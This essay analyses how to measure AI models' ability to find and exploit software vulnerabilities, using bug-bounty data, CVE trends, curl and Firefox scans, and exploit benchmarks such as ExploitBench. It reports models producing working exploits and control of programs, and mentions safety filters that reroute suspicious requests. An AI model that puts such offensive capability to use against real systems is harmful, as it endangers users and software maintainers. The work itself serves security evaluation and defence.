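In a *bug bounty* programme, a company pays outsiders for the flaws they report. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public programmes on the HackerOne platform. Most had a burst of discoveries within weeks of launch. The rate then fell roughly as 1/t^0.4, where *t* is the time since launch, which is a drop of about a quarter each time a programme doubles in age.

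Some of this drop comes from researchers leaving for newer programmes. In the simplest of the study's regressions, each new programme launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to every existing programme. Within one programme, a researcher's chance of finding another flaw falls faster than the rewards rise, so researchers can expect to earn more by moving to a newer one.

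Newcomers kept finding flaws, though. Programmes with twice as many researchers had slightly more than twice as many finds. Products with more flaws may also attract more researchers, so this doesn't prove that each newcomer adds as much as the last. Maillart and colleagues suggest that each researcher has a particular set of skills, runs out of flaws they can find with those skills, and then does better in another programme.

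The study had no data on the hours people spent searching, so it can't separate the effect of vulnerabilities running out from the effect of people leaving. This is less of a problem with AI sweeps, because a company can run the same model on the same code with the same budget for as long as it likes.

### What rediscovery reveals about the pool

If there are few flaws to find, two people searching separately should often find the same ones. The *rediscovery rate*, the share of known flaws that someone else finds independently, is therefore a clue to how many flaws there are.

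The best-known estimate of how often other people find the same flaws comes from the research organisation RAND, which studied private data on *zero-days*, flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. FCW's *Should the U.S. stockpile zero days?* (2017) reported that other people had found and publicly disclosed about 5.7% of a given stockpile after a year. CyberScoop reported 0.87% after 90 days and 40% after 14 years. These figures leave out anyone who found the same flaw and kept quiet, so the true rate is probably higher.

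Vendors' records show higher rates of independent rediscovery. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) collected records of more than 2,600 vulnerabilities and found that more than one party had independently discovered 12.7% of them. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. Ozment had earlier estimated a rate of just under 8% from Microsoft bulletins of 2002 to 2004.

Suppose outsiders disclose 57 flaws in a program in one year, including 5.7% of the flaws in a private stockpile. If every flaw is equally likely to be found, the outsiders found 5.7% of all the program's flaws, so it has about 1,000. This is the capture-recapture method, with the stockpile as the marked sample. But if outsiders were half as likely to find a stockpiled flaw as an average one, they found 11.4% of the flaws, and the program could have only 500. That could happen if the stockpile's owners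 looked in different places or had unusual skills.

A low rediscovery rate suggests either a large pool of vulnerabilities or searchers who look in different places, and the rate alone isn't enough to tell which. When a reader objected on a mailing list in 2004 that people tend to find the same bugs, Rescorla replied that the question was open and needed more study.

RAND's longer-term figure may reflect slight depletion. A constant rate of 5.7% a year would compound to 56% over 14 years, but the actual figure was 40%. One explanation is that the flaws still undiscovered after the early years are harder to find, as the probability model predicts. Another is that flaws added to the stockpile late had less time to be found.

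Rediscovery may be more common among AI models than among people. In the Pillow experiment, ten runs of a small model covered nearly everything that three stronger models reported. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from October 2026 in which three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks. If AI models find the same flaws more often than people do, rediscovery rates will rise even if the pool of vulnerabilities stays the same size.

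### The surge of 2026

Lbath and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Université Grenoble Alpes and the University of Maryland analysed 304,028 CVE records published since 2018. From January to October 2026, the CVE list gained 89,749 records, 2.3 times as many as in the same months of 2025. Monthly additions rose from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October.

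Some practitioners expect the surge in vulnerability discoveries to end once AI has searched the existing code. This assumes that vulnerabilities are what the security researcher Bruce Schneier calls "sparse" rather than "plentiful". Others argue that fixing bugs one at a time will never eliminate them all.

The study's most direct evidence on whether vulnerabilities run out is the age of the flaws, which Stenberg also tracks for curl. From July to October 2026, people reported critical and high-severity flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often per month as in 2025. If sweeps were using up the flaws in old code, people should eventually find fewer of them. Lbath and colleagues conclude that, in the code they could date, there is "no sign of exhaustion so far".

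That code is a small and possibly unusual part of the total. The researchers could date most flaws in the Linux kernel but only 2% to 3% of the others. Most of the increase in old flaws also comes from the increase in records of every kind, and old flaws' share of the dated records rose by only 6 to 9 percentage points.

It is also unclear how much of the surge is due to AI. Only 2,290 records from 2026 (2.4% to 2.8% in each quarter) list an AI system as the finder. Most records list no tool, so this is a minimum, and the study does not estimate the true share.

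One of the study's charts shows a scenario in which the surge peaks and then declines with a half-life of 10 to 24 months. The date of the peak is based on when three practitioners expect it, so the curve illustrates what depletion might look like and isn't evidence that it will happen.

Vulnerability records also tend to appear months after the flaws are found. In a sample of advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which gives vendors 120 days to fix the flaws it reports, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year since 2016. If other records take as long, one from October may describe a flaw found in June or July, and a drop in discoveries that began in September would barely show in October's records.

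Many known flaws are still in the code. Maintainers had fixed the flaws in only 5% to 26% of reports from the programmes that send them in bulk to outside projects, compared with 58% to 94% of reports from those that select them more carefully.

### Rising counts from a shrinking pool

More people were searching in 2026. Records from January to October credit 10,326 different finders, 2.6 times as many as a year earlier. There were only 2.1 times as many records naming a finder, so records per credited finder fell by about a fifth. This could be an early sign of depletion, but 70% of the credits went to first-time finders, who may be less productive than experienced ones.

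Reporting may have changed as well. Six issuers, including GitHub, Oracle and the Linux kernel, account for two thirds of the increase, and any of them could shift the total by grouping flaws differently. But one issuer's change of policy could not explain how widespread the increase was, because about two thirds of the largest issuers published more records and the number of records rose for every class of vulnerability.

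Vulnerability records that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8-fold, while third-party records rose 1.6-fold. Lbath and colleagues take this as a sign that code owners have gained the most from AI, since they always had access to the code. The pattern would be the same if vendors had decided to spend more on searching for vulnerabilities.

CVE records can't show how often searches succeed, because they leave out the searches that found nothing. They also don't give the amount of code searched or computing time used for each find. Lbath and colleagues recommend that people who search for vulnerabilities with AI publish how many targets and reports each result comes from, which would supply part of the missing information.

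Better models can also keep the number of vulnerabilities found high while the pool of remaining ones shrinks, as in the worked example when model B replaces model A for the third run.

A stronger searcher may also find flaws that no earlier one could. Suppose the program in the example has another 500 flaws that A can never find, and B has a 0.2 chance of finding each one. After A's first sweep, 459 flaws within A's reach remain. B then finds 368 flaws, including all but six of the remaining easy ones, and developers fix them, which leaves 591 flaws within B's reach. The easy flaws are almost gone, but the *effective pool*, the targets that the best current searcher has some chance of finding, has grown from 459 to 591.

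There is some evidence that a new model can find flaws in real software that earlier searches missed. Outside firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 Mythos Preview findings they assessed, and Lbath and colleagues judge that the model reached expert accuracy on code that experts and fuzzers had examined for years. But the history of OpenSSL is a reason for caution, since an old flaw may have survived only because few people looked for it.

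Industry-wide vulnerability totals can also rise because of records from thousands of rarely searched projects, even while a heavily scanned program such as curl has little left for current models to find. Correcting a comparison of two models for depletion therefore requires the history of searches and fixes in the program they both searched.

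## Repeated AI scans of live software: curl and Firefox

Much of that history is public for curl, because Stenberg writes about most of the scans and the maintainers judge every report themselves. Mozilla has published less about Firefox, but enough to work out what changed between one Claude model's search and the next.

### curl before and during the Mythos scan

AI tools were finding vulnerabilities in curl months before Mythos Preview arrived. AISLE says its system had led to 24 code changes and five CVEs by the time curl closed its paid bug bounty. Stenberg reported in his newsletter *Daniel's week* of 13 December 2025 that AI tools had found all three vulnerabilities then waiting for the January release.

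Stenberg estimated in May 2026 that three AI tools, from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI (Codex Security), had together prompted 200 to 300 bug fixes over eight to ten months. Probably a dozen or more of the bugs they found became CVEs. The total number of fixes isn't huge for curl, which merged 282 from all sources in the seven weeks before its April release. But these were the bugs that AI tools found most easily, so they are the most likely to affect a comparison with the next AI tool.

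Anthropic had offered Stenberg access to Mythos Preview, but after weeks of delay someone else ran the scan and sent him a report, which arrived on 6 May. The scan covered 178,000 lines of code, and the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explains, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. The report also listed about twenty bugs not classed as vulnerabilities, and hardly any of these were false alarms.

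Stenberg saw no evidence that this setup found more advanced flaws than earlier tools had, but added that it might be much better on other software. Stenberg said the earlier tools had led to more fixes because they "had many more and easier bugs to find". If so, the low count can't show that Mythos Preview was no better than its predecessors. Stenberg also observed that the model found only familiar kinds of error. That observation doesn't depend on counts, but it applied to every AI tool that had searched curl, so it doesn't distinguish a strong tool from a weak one.

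It is also unclear how hard the model searched, and Stenberg didn't know what the scan had cost. According to the report, curl is one of the most fuzzed and audited C programs in existence, and finds in its most heavily used parts were unlikely. That assessment may have affected how closely the model looked there. The model also used curl's list of past vulnerabilities to look for similar ones, so earlier searches had given it examples to work from as well as removing bugs it could have found.

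### What the May scan left behind

Later in May, with about half the release cycle still to go, curl had a record twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for publication. Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that reports were arriving at twice the rate of 2025. The release on 24 June fixed 18 vulnerabilities.

At least one of these flaws was in code that Mythos Preview had searched. *AISLE Discovers 6 CVEs in curl, Including Oldest Issue Ever* (AISLE, 2026) describes a flaw, first shipped in March 2001, that let curl reuse an existing connection after the user had changed security certificates. AISLE says the find was part of the wave of research that followed Stenberg's post about the Mythos scan. The Mythos report had listed connection reuse among the areas it covered.

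The June release also gives a rough idea of how much the scan missed. Mythos Preview had found one of the 18 vulnerabilities. Some of the other 17 may have entered the code after the scan, and curl's team may already have known about others. If only half of the 17 were in the code and still unknown at the time of the scan, the model found about one in ten of the flaws that turned up within seven weeks. A shortage of flaws to find therefore can't fully explain the low count.

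This is evidence against the model as it was run in May, but it compares one scan with the combined work of everyone else searching curl. Results also varied widely between searchers. AISLE credits itself with six of the 18 and the next most successful AI-powered organisation with three, but doesn't say how much effort either put in. In early June an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week on curl, presumably using OpenAI's models. According to Stenberg's newsletter of 12 June 2026, this produced 22 issues and one confirmed vulnerability. The Mythos scan also produced one confirmed vulnerability.

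The pattern repeated after the summer. curl accepted no vulnerability reports in July, to give its maintainers a rest (Stenberg, 2026, *What the bliss taught us*). On 24 August, only three CVEs were pending, and Mythos, Codex Security and ZeroPath were finding nothing more. AISLE's six CVEs followed within days.

On 15 September Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw that curl rated high severity, the first to get that rating since October 2023. A malicious server could in principle have used it to run code on the computer of someone uploading a file, but Stenberg (2026), in *A UAF turned RCE*, thought a crash much more likely. Tong had used OSS Scanner, Anthropic's scanning service. The model behind the service is unknown, so a newer model may have found what Mythos had missed, or Mythos itself may have found it with more time or a better harness. The flaw may also have been added to the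 code after Mythos's earlier scan.

The October release fixed 24 vulnerabilities. In his newsletter of 9 October 2026, Stenberg called this a record for a single cycle, and the cycle was two weeks shorter than usual.

AISLE found most of them. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, credits the company's tools with 35 published CVEs in about a year, more than any other group or person. The post links to an AISLE announcement whose title gives a total of 24 CVEs from one audit, 18 of them in the October release. The other six match the August finds. AISLE therefore found 5 in 2025, 6 in June 2026 and 24 in the audit, which adds up to Stenberg's 35.

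The number of these catches rose even though developers fixed what AISLE found, most likely because AISLE searched harder or improved its system. Stenberg says several AISLE engineers spent a lot of time on curl, and AISLE describes the system as "model-agnostic", meaning it can run on different language models.

| Search of curl | Reported | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| AISLE, 2025 | 29 valid findings | 5 |
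| Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 5 vulnerabilities and about 20 bugs | 1 |
| AISLE, for the June release | No total given | 6 |
| Trail of Bits, June | 22 issues | 1 |
| Mythos, Codex Security and ZeroPath, by 24 August | Nothing new | 0 |
| AISLE, August to October | 29 in the first batch | 24 |
| OSS Scanner, September | 1 high-severity flaw | 1 |
| OSS Scanner, November | 45 vulnerabilities and 23 bugs | 5 |
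| OSS Scanner, December | 25 findings | Not yet assessed |

Published fixes may also have helped later searches. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, describes "an army of AI-using researchers" who feed each new set of CVEs to their models to look for similar mistakes or gaps in the fixes. A fix in curl can therefore make related targets easier to find, which partly offsets depletion. The probability model doesn't include this effect, since in it a fix removes one target without making the others easier to find.

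The latest figures could be the start of depletion, but curl had also become stricter about what it counted. The April release fixed about 1.1 vulnerabilities for each week of its cycle, the June release 2.3 and the October release 4. The release due on 9 December had 19 pending as of Stenberg's newsletter of 5 December 2026, or 2.4 a week. According to his newsletter of 21 November 2026, curl received eight new reports in one week of November and confirmed none.

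### A higher bar for low severity

Nearly all of curl's vulnerabilities have low or medium severity, and the line between a low-severity vulnerability and an ordinary bug has moved. In October Stenberg announced a plan to reject more reports on the grounds that the flaws don't hurt any users. Many of the newly reported flaws depend on odd sequences of actions or combinations of options that real programs are unlikely to use. Stenberg calls the number of such combinations "almost infinite". If every combination that caused a fault counted as a vulnerability, curl might never appear to run out of vulnerabilities.

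The maintainers considered dismissing low-severity reports but decided against it because the CVE Program has an appeals process, and someone else would then assign the numbers. Instead, they now use a label for reports that turn out not to be vulnerabilities, including issues too minor to rate as low. Stenberg (2026), in *Scrutinize our assessments*, invites outsiders to challenge these decisions. Since 26 October, reports of low and medium severity have been public from the start.

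OSS Scanner's November batch of 45 reports was one of the first large sets that curl judged by the stricter standard. The maintainers confirmed five of them (11%), compared with 15% to 16% of reports in the spring. At the spring rate they would have confirmed about seven, so the difference could easily be chance. The share of reports that described no real defect differed more clearly. It was 9% for the batch and roughly 40% for reports earlier in 2026, after subtracting the confirmed vulnerabilities and the 43% or so that Stenberg counted as ordinary bugs. By that measure OSS Scanner was much more accurate than the average reporter, even though a smaller share of its reports became CVEs.

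The stricter standard makes newer tools look worse compared with older ones. AISLE's five CVEs from 2025 and the one from Mythos Preview in May all predate the change, and some might not qualify now. A fairer method would be for the maintainers to grade old and new reports together by one standard, without knowing which tool produced each.

High-severity finds in curl are far too few to rank models by, although a change to the lowest category shouldn't affect them. By Stenberg's count in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), the September flaw was only the third with that rating since 2021.

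### The age of newly found flaws

Stenberg's *Approaching zero bugs?* (2026) proposes a way to detect depletion without relying on the number of finds. For each vulnerability, the curl project records how long it had been in the code when someone reported it. Once tools have found almost all the vulnerabilities in the old code, those left will be ones developers added recently, so the age of new finds should fall towards zero.

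This measure has the advantage of depending less on search effort than Ozment and Schechter's count of reports of OpenBSD's original flaws, which rises with effort. If twice as many people search, they should find more old flaws and more new ones, and the mix of ages may hardly change.

Stenberg plotted the average and median age of curl's vulnerabilities and the rate of bug fixes, all of which should fall as bugs run out. Soon after the April release, none had started to fall. Stenberg cautioned that data from a single project are weak evidence, but later events also suggest that curl's bugs were not running out. In June AISLE found the flaw from 2001, the oldest anyone had reported in curl. In November Stenberg counted a little over 200 bug fixes in just over three weeks, or roughly 60 a week, up from about 40 a week before the April release.

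Stenberg's averages cover every vulnerability in curl's history, so new ones change them slowly. Suppose the 188 vulnerabilities that curl had published by the end of April had an average age of seven years. If the 18 in the June release had all been one year old, the overall average would still have been about 6.5 years. The median age of the vulnerabilities fixed in each release would show such a drop immediately.

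The average age of the flaws fixed in each release can also rise while the number left in the software falls. Suppose a release fixes ten old flaws and ten new ones. A year later, half of the old flaws are gone, and AI review of new code has cut the number of new flaws even more, so a release fixes five old flaws and two new ones. Old flaws now make up 71% of the fixes, up from 50%, although there are fewer flaws of both kinds. A better model could also raise this share by finding old flaws that earlier models missed.

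The opposite error occurs when people mainly search new code. Mozilla planned to have its system check each change to Firefox as developers make it. The flaws this finds will be only hours or days old, no matter how many older ones remain elsewhere.

A flaw's age is more useful for showing that the software still had undiscovered flaws than for comparing models. When a new model finds a 20-year-old flaw, every earlier search must have missed it, but an older model might still have found it on another run.

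### Firefox and the change of harness

The Firefox numbers look like a cleaner comparison of two models. Anthropic's researchers searched Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6 for two weeks and found 22 vulnerabilities, and the fixes went into Firefox 148. Mythos Preview then found the 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of these high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

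People often treat these results as if both models had searched the same version of Firefox with the same setup, which would make Mythos Preview about twelve times as productive. In fact, Anthropic ran the Opus search with its own tools, while the 271 came from a later version of the code and a system that Mozilla built in between. (Anthropic did give both models the same version, Firefox 147, in a separate test of whether they could build working attacks.)

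Mozilla began building its harness after fixing the flaws that Anthropic had reported in February. At first, it had Opus 4.6 look only for ways out of the *sandbox*, the barrier between the part of the browser that handles a web page and the rest of the computer, which is meant to contain an attacker who takes over that part. Engineers watched the model work and adjusted its instructions. They then ran many copies at once, each on its own virtual machine with one file to search, and added steps to choose the files, remove duplicates and track the fixes. By the time Mozilla got access to Mythos Preview, it only had to swap the model.

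This was a big improvement on Mozilla's first attempts, in which models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 read the code without running anything and raised too many false alarms. The new harness requires a working test case, so a bug counts only if the model both identifies it and triggers it. Mozilla says that newer models are better at both finding bugs and writing test cases. Some of the 271 could therefore be flaws that Opus 4.6 would have identified as possible bugs but failed to trigger. This doesn't matter to a maintainer who only wants proven bugs, but it does matter when comparing which flaws the two models can detect.

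Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025, 60 to 70 in each of February and March 2026, and 423 in April. The April total includes the 271 bugs fixed in Firefox 150 and 41 that outsiders reported. Mozilla found the other 111 itself: roughly a third with Mythos Preview but fixed in other releases, a third with other models in the same pipeline, and a third by other methods such as fuzzing.

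So in April Mozilla fixed about 308 bugs that Mythos Preview had found in the pipeline and about 37 that other models had found there. This comparison is fairer than 271 to 22 because the harness was the same, and the ratio is still about eight to one. But Mozilla doesn't say how much computing time each model got. It may have switched nearly all its machines to Mythos Preview as soon as it could, in which case the other models found fewer bugs because they hardly ran.

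April's total counts the fixes shipped that month, so it also reflects how quickly developers worked. If they had needed another month to finish, the same findings would have produced a lower peak.

### How much depletion could have mattered

Mozilla's figures also allow a rough limit on the effect of depletion. In February and March, Mozilla fixed 60 to 100 more bugs than it would have at the 2025 rate. A generous estimate assumes that AI models found all of these, along with the 37 that other models contributed in April, and that Mythos Preview would have found every one if they had still been in the code. Mythos Preview's total would then rise from about 308 to at most 445, or by less than half. The estimate is generous because some of the extra fixes came from a rise in outside reports. The change of harness and the unknown difference in computing time could easily have had a larger effect.

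Depletion could have greatly lowered Mythos Preview's count in curl. Earlier AI tools had already found a dozen or more vulnerabilities that became CVEs, and Mythos Preview found one. On the original code, its count would have been between one, if it missed all the earlier vulnerabilities, and 13 or more, if it found them all. The published results don't show where in that range it would have fallen.

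Mozilla and curl rate severity differently, which makes their counts of high-severity bugs hard to compare. Mozilla generally gives a high rating to a *use-after-free*, an error in which a program keeps using memory it has already freed. AISLE found two use-after-free errors for curl's June release, but curl's maintainers, who give more weight to how likely an attack is in practice, rated neither of them high. The difference between 180 high-severity bugs in Firefox and none in curl may therefore be due as much to the two rating systems as to the code.

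Mozilla wrote in May that it had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden bugs, and its scans were still concentrating on selected files and functions. It also published a sample of the bugs that AI models had helped it find, including one that was 15 years old and another that was 20. The sample shows that earlier searches had missed old flaws, but it doesn't show that only Mythos Preview could find them, because Mozilla doesn't say which model found each bug.

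### The runs that would have settled it

For Firefox, the missing test is to run Opus 4.6 in Mozilla's finished pipeline on the code that Mythos Preview searched, with the same files and budget. If Opus 4.6 found 200 of the 271 bugs, the jump would be mostly due to the harness, and if it found 30, mostly due to the model. Checkers would also have to examine any bugs that Opus 4.6 found and Mythos Preview missed, since a list made only from Mythos Preview's finds favours that model.

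Someone could still do this test. Opus 4.6 was already in use before Mozilla published the fixes, so the fixes can't have been in its training data. The harness would only have to keep the model from looking them up online. Mozilla may already have part of the answer, since it ran Opus 4.6 in an early version of the harness, but it hasn't published how many bugs the model found.

For curl, a reader of Stenberg's blog suggested running Mythos Preview on an older version of the code, before the other AI tools had searched it. Stenberg left this to others because he was mainly interested in improving curl. The test would show how many of the dozen or more earlier CVEs the model could find for itself, which the May scan couldn't measure. But developers had published fixes for many of those CVEs months before the scan, so Mythos Preview may have seen some of them in training.

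The version of curl that Mythos Preview searched in May is now a better test because more of its flaws are known. curl's June and October releases alone fixed 42 vulnerabilities, and each advisory lists the affected versions, so testers can work out which flaws were already present in May. They could then run Mythos Preview and an older model such as Opus 4.6 on that version several times each, with equal budgets. Both models predate nearly all of those fixes, and with dozens of known flaws, the result would no longer depend on a single find.

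## Old and new models tested on the same software

Firefox and curl both still lack a matched comparison in which the old and new models search a frozen snapshot of the software from before the first sweep, using the same harness and effort.

Testing both models on the same software can still favour one of them. The result depends on whether the models get the same number of runs or the same budget, and on the harness. If engineers spent months fitting the harness's instructions to the old model's behaviour, the new model may do worse in it than in one built for it.

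Anthropic has published two tests of roughly this kind, one on a large set of open-source projects and one on Firefox 147, and has repeated both with later models.

### Crashes in open-source projects

The larger test uses projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software. Each project has *entry points*, places where a fuzzer can feed data into the program. The model gets an entry point, looks for a way to crash the program, and tries to use the crash to take control of the program. Anthropic grades the worst crash the model produces on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash (tier 1) to complete control over what the program does next (tier 5).

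For *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points in about 1,000 projects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each reached tier 1 between 150 and 175 times, tier 2 about 100 times and tier 3 once. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes in tiers 1 and 2, a handful in tiers 3 and 4, and ten in tier 5.

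Mythos Preview crashed a little more than twice as many entry points as either older model. That is a big improvement, but much smaller than the twelvefold jump that people infer from the Firefox counts of 22 and 271. The difference is more striking at the top of the scale, since neither older model got past tier 3.

These are counts of entry points, and several entry points can lead to the same faulty code. The projects average seven entry points each, so the 595 crashes could come from far fewer than 595 flaws.

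Carlini and colleagues don't say whether all three models searched the same versions of the software. Anthropic runs the test regularly, and the ten targets where Mythos Preview reached tier 5 were "fully patched", which suggests that it updates the software between models. Updating it would make Mythos Preview look worse than it is. In the worst case, developers had fixed every crash Opus 4.6 found, and Mythos Preview would have found them all too. Its total on the same versions would then have been around 850, nearly three and a half times Opus 4.6's instead of just over twice. Repairs usually take longer than the few months between these models, so the true effect was probably much smaller.

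By June Anthropic had changed the test. The system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, describes a set of about 830 entry points in 228 projects, all with inputs already known to cause a crash. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview crashed 76.7% of these, compared with about 9% in April. Nearly all of that increase must come from leaving out the entry points with no known crash.

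The June set is selected in the opposite way from a depleted set, because it contains only entry points where an earlier search found a crash. A new model gets no credit for a crash anywhere else. If earlier Claude models found many of the known crashes, the set also favours models that resemble them, but the system card doesn't say who found the crashes.

The published totals also don't show how much Mythos Preview can do that Claude Opus 4.8 can't. Mythos Preview crashed 76.7% of the entry points in the June set, and Opus 4.8 crashed 61.5%. If Mythos Preview crashed every entry point that Opus 4.8 did, it added 15.2% of the set, or about 126 entry points. If the two overlapped as little as possible, it added 38.5%, or about 320. A second run of Opus 4.8 would crash some of these added entry points.

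### Exploits for Firefox 147

The Firefox test instead measures whether a model can turn known crashes into working *exploits*, programs that use a flaw to do something the software is supposed to prevent. Opus 4.6 had already found the crashes in Firefox 147. According to Carlini and colleagues, it had turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got partial control another 29 times.

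According to Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, the test had 250 trials, five for each of the 50 categories of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found. In every trial, the model being tested received the crashes from all 50 categories and was told to start from one category. Part of its task was to work out which crashes were worth pursuing.

Mythos Preview relied on the same two bugs in almost every successful trial, whichever category it had started from. Anthropic then removed the crashes caused by those two bugs and repeated the test. *Firefox 147*, a web page that gives the figures from the system card's charts, reports that the share of trials with full exploits fell from 72.4% to 4.4%. The share with at least partial control hardly changed, going from 84.0% to 85.2%.

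Across both versions of the test, Mythos Preview exploited four distinct bugs and Opus 4.6 exploited one, unreliably. Mythos Preview leads by about 90 to 1 in successful trials and 4 to 1 in bugs exploited. The ratio of successful trials is some indication of danger, because an attacker may need only one exploit that works every time, but it is a poor measure of how many different flaws the model could exploit.

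Removing the two bugs unexpectedly improved Sonnet 4.6's results. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic's testers suspected that the model had recognised the two bugs as promising but used up its effort failing to exploit them. Without them, it explored the other bugs more deeply. As in files with several flaws, removing some targets seems to have made the others easier, so a weak model could look better on a pool with some targets removed than on the original pool.

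The test also uses only bugs that Opus 4.6 could find, so it can't show what Mythos Preview would do with flaws that only Mythos Preview finds. The test environment leaves out the browser's process sandbox and other defences, so a success there would not be enough to take over a real user's computer.

### Later models and ExploitBench

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a third test, ExploitBench, built by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley. It covers 41 repaired flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it. Automatic checks then credit the model with up to 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code.

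This is close to a matched comparison, because every model gets the same harness and up to 300 turns per attempt. Mythos Preview gained full control with 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so with any of the flaws in the same harness, though one succeeded with two in a proprietary harness. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, and the benchmark's creators verified the results.

Anthropic's system cards for Mythos 5, from June, and Mythos 5.1, from September, extend all three tests to later models:

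| Model | OSS-Fuzz: any crash | OSS-Fuzz: targets with full control | Firefox 147: working exploits | ExploitBench: average capabilities out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 61.5% | 0 | 8.8% | 5.56 |
| Mythos Preview | 76.7% | 12 | 70.8% | 9.90 |
| Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 | 88.4% | 10.75 |
| Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 | 52.4% | Not given here |
| Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 | 98.0% | 12.61 |

The last three models find crashes at about the same rate but differ widely in how well they exploit them. With about 830 entry points, a gap of one or two percentage points in the crash rate could easily be chance. Mythos 5.1 gained full control of 17 targets and Opus 5 of four, and that gap is much less likely to be chance, though the gap between 17 and 13 could be.

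There are two plausible reasons for the cluster around 80%. The models may be equally good at finding crashes, or the test may be near its ceiling, with the other 20% of entry points out of reach for all of them. A ceiling is a serious possibility because Anthropic chose entry points with known crashes. The Firefox test is certainly near its ceiling, since Mythos 5.1 failed only five of the 250 trials. That leaves almost no room to show an improvement by Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Anthropic found it better at discovering vulnerabilities, but measuring how much better will require a different test.

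Rerunning the old model matters even on a frozen snapshot, because its published score can go out of date. CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known vulnerabilities, tests whether a model can reproduce each one from a description. Mythos Preview's system card lists scores of 67% for Opus 4.6 and 83% for Mythos Preview. But Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) uses 74% for Opus 4.6, following a note in the system card for Opus 4.7. The revision cuts Mythos Preview's lead from 16 points to 9, although neither model had changed. On the Firefox test, Mythos Preview scored 72.4% in April and 70.8% in June, a difference of only four trials.

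Another benchmark, ExploitGym, gave models two hours on each of 898 known flaws. Each model ran in the harness its developer recommends, so the results reflect the harness as well as the model. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 tasks and Opus 4.6 in 15, a ratio of about ten. Counting any route to control, including through a different flaw, raises the totals to 226 and 36 and lowers the ratio to about six.

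Equal limits on time or turns don't make the cost equal. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces a lower price than for the 5.1 models, so Mythos 5.2 would get more attempts if the comparison equalized spending instead of turns.

Testers also need access to the model without its safeguards. The public gets Mythos 5 as Claude Fable 5, which is the same model with filters that usually pass suspicious requests to Opus 4.8. On ExploitBench, the filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts. An outsider who compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 on these tasks would mostly be comparing Opus 4.8 with itself, and would conclude that Fable 5 was no better.

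### When the fixes are already public

The main weakness of a frozen snapshot is contamination by published fixes, write-ups and exploits. Contamination makes the new model look better than it is, whereas depletion usually makes it look worse.

When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit a set of known flaws in the Linux kernel, it referred in a few cases to walkthroughs that other people had published. This is one reason they turned to undiscovered flaws.

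ExploitBench gives every model the patch, so a model that remembers the fix has no advantage. But the test then can't measure how well models find vulnerabilities, and remembering published exploits could still help. Memory seems an unlikely explanation in at least one case. Lee writes that Mythos Preview carried out a plan that he had discussed privately with another expert and dismissed as too complex, and that no public information described the technique.

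Another remedy is to use only flaws that became public after every model's training data ends. Cheng and colleagues did this with SCONE-bench, a test on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. They used 12 contracts from attacks reported after 1 January 2026, the latest cutoff of any model in the test. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 in simulation, for a total of $35 million, and the next-best model got about $20 million. With so few contracts, one or two can decide the result. Only one other model could exploit the truebit contract, and no other model could exploit makina.

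The same cutoff supports Mythos Preview's result on Firefox 147. Mozilla published the fixes after 1 January, so they are unlikely to have been in the model's training data. This is less certain for Mythos 5.1, because the fixes had been public for roughly half a year when Anthropic reported its 98% result. Any set of targets chosen by date will eventually have this problem, and replacing the targets makes it harder to compare new scores with old ones.

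Testers who can't avoid contamination can try to measure it by comparing results on flaws published before and after the new model's training cutoff. Suppose the new model leads the old one by 30 points on the earlier flaws and by 10 on the later ones. If the old model's training ended before any of the flaws became public, testers can use its scores to check whether one group is easier. If it scores about the same on both, the new model's smaller lead on the later flaws would suggest that memory accounts for some of the 30 points.

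Testing on unpublished flaws avoids the problem altogether, as testing on unpublished problems does in mathematics. The old and new models would search the same current version of a program before anyone reports what either has found. But nobody knows the total number of flaws, and someone has to check everything the models find.

Unpatched flaws could also serve as a temporary holdout set. In April, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. Testers could run other models on the affected code before the patches arrive, without asking anyone to delay a fix. But if the set contains only flaws that Mythos Preview found, that model automatically gets a perfect score. A fair set would also need flaws found by people and other models.

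For some unrepaired flaws, Anthropic has published a *cryptographic commitment*, a short code computed from a report of the flaw. The code doesn't reveal the report, but once the report is public, anyone can check that the two match. Testers could publish such a code for their list of targets before running any model. Once they released the list, readers could check that they hadn't dropped the targets their preferred model missed.

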